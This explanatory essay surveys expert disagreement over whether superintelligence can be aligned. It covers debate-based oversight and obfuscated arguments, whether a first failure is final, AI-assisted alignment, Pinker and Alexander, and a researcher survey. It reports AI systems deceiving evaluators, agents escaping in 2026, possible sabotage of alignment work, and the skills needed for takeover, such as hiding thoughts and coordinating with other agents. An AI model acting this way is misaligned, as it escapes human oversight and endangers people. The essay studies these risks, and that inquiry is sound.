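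Beth Barnes discovered obfuscated arguments in experiments at OpenAI. Human debaters argued about the answers to physics problems in front of a judge who did not know the physics. Barnes found several flaws in the procedure and fixed all but the last, which was that a dishonest debater could win with an argument so complicated that neither side could find the mistake in it. When the dishonest debater asked where the mistake was, the honest one could only say that there was probably one somewhere.

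More intelligence does not remove this problem, because even a superintelligence has limits. If a false argument has one mistake in 1,000 steps, and the honest system has time to check only 50, it will find the mistake 5% of the time.

This episode suggests where the two men disagree. Irving wants to "buy the future", meaning to learn about superintelligence before it exists. One way is to study the most advanced models available, as the companies do. He would add mathematical models of superintelligent systems and small experiments that isolate a particular obstacle. Without using any AI, Barnes found an obstacle to supervising superintelligence, which shows that such work can succeed. But several years later that obstacle still has no good solution, as Yudkowsky would expect.

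Bensinger and colleagues argue that a theory of how superintelligence will behave can be properly tested only once, when the system really could take over. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he hopes to make progress without a perfect test, by showing that some methods fail in a simplified setting while others work, so that companies know which to scale up. Nobody can yet prove that any method of scalable oversight would work even in such a setting. Experiments on current models are also limited, because the models' accuracy drops after a few rounds of debate, whereas people can argue productively for hours.

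### Would the first failure be final?

Developers usually get AI systems to work by trial and error. Bensinger and colleagues expect this to stop working with superintelligence, because one failure could kill everyone. In his *Time* essay, Irving says an AI would need just four kinds of skill to kill everyone. *Media Monitor* lists them as hacking, persuading people to act for the AI, hiding its thoughts and coordinating with other agents. Irving considers all four very close to what companies already train for.

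However, if AI improves gradually, clumsy attempts to take over should come before competent ones. OpenAI's escaped agents did only limited damage, and Axios reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that today's systems cannot make humanity lose control. Developers therefore still have a chance to learn from their mistakes.

Bensinger and colleagues reply that the first systems to deceive their evaluators are bad at it, so some observers wrongly conclude that the behaviour is harmless. Recognising the danger also doesn't make a system safe, and a company that stops out of caution cannot make its competitors stop. After the escapes in the summer of 2026, Anthropic's progress continued at about twice its earlier pace, according to METR. Whether a failure is final thus depends partly on how companies and governments respond to earlier ones, and not only on technical factors.

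### Christiano on asking AI for the solution

Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. According to Patel's summary of their November 2026 conversation, Christiano thinks better grading of models' work and fixes for cheating will help for the next few model generations. But he does not think any single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

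Several weak approaches could add up to a strong one. If three methods each have a 30% chance of working and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 66%. If they all fail for the same reason, the chance stays at 30%. Irving describes the companies' plans as a mixture of such approaches: training models to have good character, using AI to help supervise AI, and monitoring closely for bad behaviour. Yudkowsky thinks these methods share a weakness, because they all rely on evidence from systems that cannot yet take over.

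Christiano's remaining hope is that AI systems will work out how to align their successors during the intelligence explosion. Bensinger and colleagues say that plans to use unaligned AI for this are unsound. An AI clever enough to solve the problem might also be clever enough to sabotage the solution, so developers would have to trust it before they knew how to make it trustworthy. One answer is that the AI systems needn't be superintelligent, because they may only have to do a lot of ordinary research that people can check. This works if alignment consists mostly of such research, but not if the decisive step is an insight that people aren't intelligent enough to judge.

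Irving explains the difficulty of alignment with a thought experiment. If developers already had a perfectly aligned superintelligence and could send it back in time to supervise its own training, today's methods might be good enough. In reality, each system has to learn from a weaker one, and nobody knows whether good behaviour survives many such steps. If each generation had a 95% chance of preserving it, the chance that it survived ten generations would be about 60%.

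### Pinker and Alexander on whether there is a problem

Steven Pinker denies much of what Yudkowsky and Irving take for granted. In the autumn of 2026, Scott Alexander was annoyed by Pinker's social media posts and challenged him to a public debate about AI. Pinker replied with an open letter because he thought a debate in person would be confrontational and a bad way to find the truth. Alexander agreed about debates in his reply of 6 October, *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026).

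Pinker's first argument is that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it cannot know more about the world than observation and experiment reveal. He thinks people who predict doom instead treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through people to an all-knowing AI.

Alexander says he needs only the common-sense claim that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will surpass people. He notes that Pinker doubted further improvement in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and that the models improved anyway each time. One example in the 2022 exchange was a puzzle about adding one trophy to two others, which GPT-3 got wrong. Alexander also cites research that finds a general factor of mental ability in rats and primates as well as people. He says AI models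 show a similar pattern, in that the models best at translation also tend to be best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, often without special training in each.

Alexander is right about the record, and Pinker's belief that abilities come separately now looks weak for language models. But Pinker's point about experiments still holds, because intelligence alone cannot speed up a drug trial. Bensinger and colleagues partly agree. They don't expect a civilisation that thinks 10,000 times faster to develop technology 10,000 times faster, but they do expect it to need fewer tests, as designers of space probes do when they plan carefully and run simulations.

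Yudkowsky and Irving both assume that AI will become powerful enough to defeat humanity, and they argue about whether people can give it good aims first. Pinker questions whether it will become that powerful, so this part of the exchange is not about alignment. Someone who agrees with him has little reason to care how hard alignment is.

### Does unfamiliarity explain the disagreement?

Sceptics may not have studied the arguments. Severin Field, who later led the interviews with 25 researchers about automated AI research, tested this idea in a survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 responded. Of the respondents, about 66% were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers, most of whom came from a fellowship that Field had taken part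 in. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that it would have no goals of its own, that people could switch it off if it misbehaved, and that others overstated the risks. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself and put more weight on safety research. The table gives the share of all respondents who agreed with each statement and each group's average answer on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

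| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Future AI will be a tool without its own goals | 37% | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| We can always turn AI off if it behaves badly | 35% | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

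The groups had similar views on whether AI would develop a drive to preserve itself, but differed much more on whether people could turn it off anyway. Many academics seem to accept part of the argument that AI is dangerous but not its conclusion.

About 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and 58% said the same of scalable oversight. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but 21% is the share who knew it at least fairly well. Respondents who knew more were somewhat more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

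Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement. The evidence for this is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. The cause could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about alignment. The 15% who knew about scalable oversight but trusted the off switch were only about four people.

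Field also gave each respondent one of four short texts to read. Three warned about the dangers of technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI misuse. None changed opinions by much. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but FRI's sceptics hardly changed their views after two months of argument either.

Unfamiliarity does seem to matter for some people. The mathematician Timothy Gowers used to worry more about climate change than about AI. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) writes that he had thought much less about extinction from AI and did not know how worried he ought to be. Knowing little made him unsure rather than dismissive. He joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety and decided to study the question properly.

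Unfamiliarity with the alignment literature cannot explain why specialists disagree. Yudkowsky, Irving, Christiano, Hubinger and Pope all know the literature well and have contributed to it. Yet their views range from thinking the problem is basically solved to thinking current institutions cannot solve it. If every AI researcher learned the theory, average concern might rise, but the new experts would probably spread out across the same range.

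### What a later date would change

Yudkowsky and Irving both think superintelligence could come within a few years, and both would be more hopeful if it came much later. They disagree about the path, specifically how much work alignment takes and therefore whether it will be solved before superintelligence arrives.

Two hypothetical forecasters show how the arrival date of superintelligence affects such a disagreement. Both expect disaster if it arrives before alignment is solved. One thinks the chance that alignment is still unsolved halves with every three years of research, while the other thinks it halves every 40 years.

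| Years until superintelligence | Chance of disaster if alignment is easier | Chance of disaster if alignment is harder | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a year | 89% | 99% | 10 |
| 3 | 50% | 95% | 45 |
| 15 | 3% | 77% | 74 |
| 100 | Under 1% | 18% | 18 |

If superintelligence is three years away, the figures are close to Irving's estimate and MIRI's. If it arrives 12 years later than that, the two forecasters disagree more, because only one of them thinks the extra time is enough. They nearly agree only if superintelligence is almost here or generations away, and even then they disagree about how hard alignment is.

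Expecting AGI sooner might change more minds among the academics in Field's survey, where 42% of respondents thought it was too far away to be worth worrying about. But it would not answer Pinker, who objects to the idea of an all-powerful intelligence at any time.

If Christiano's hope is right, AI could do decades of alignment research in a few months, so calendar years would also matter less than the table implies. People would still have to decide whether to trust the results, and Irving expects the debates that bear on that decision to stay unresolved until it is too late to change course.
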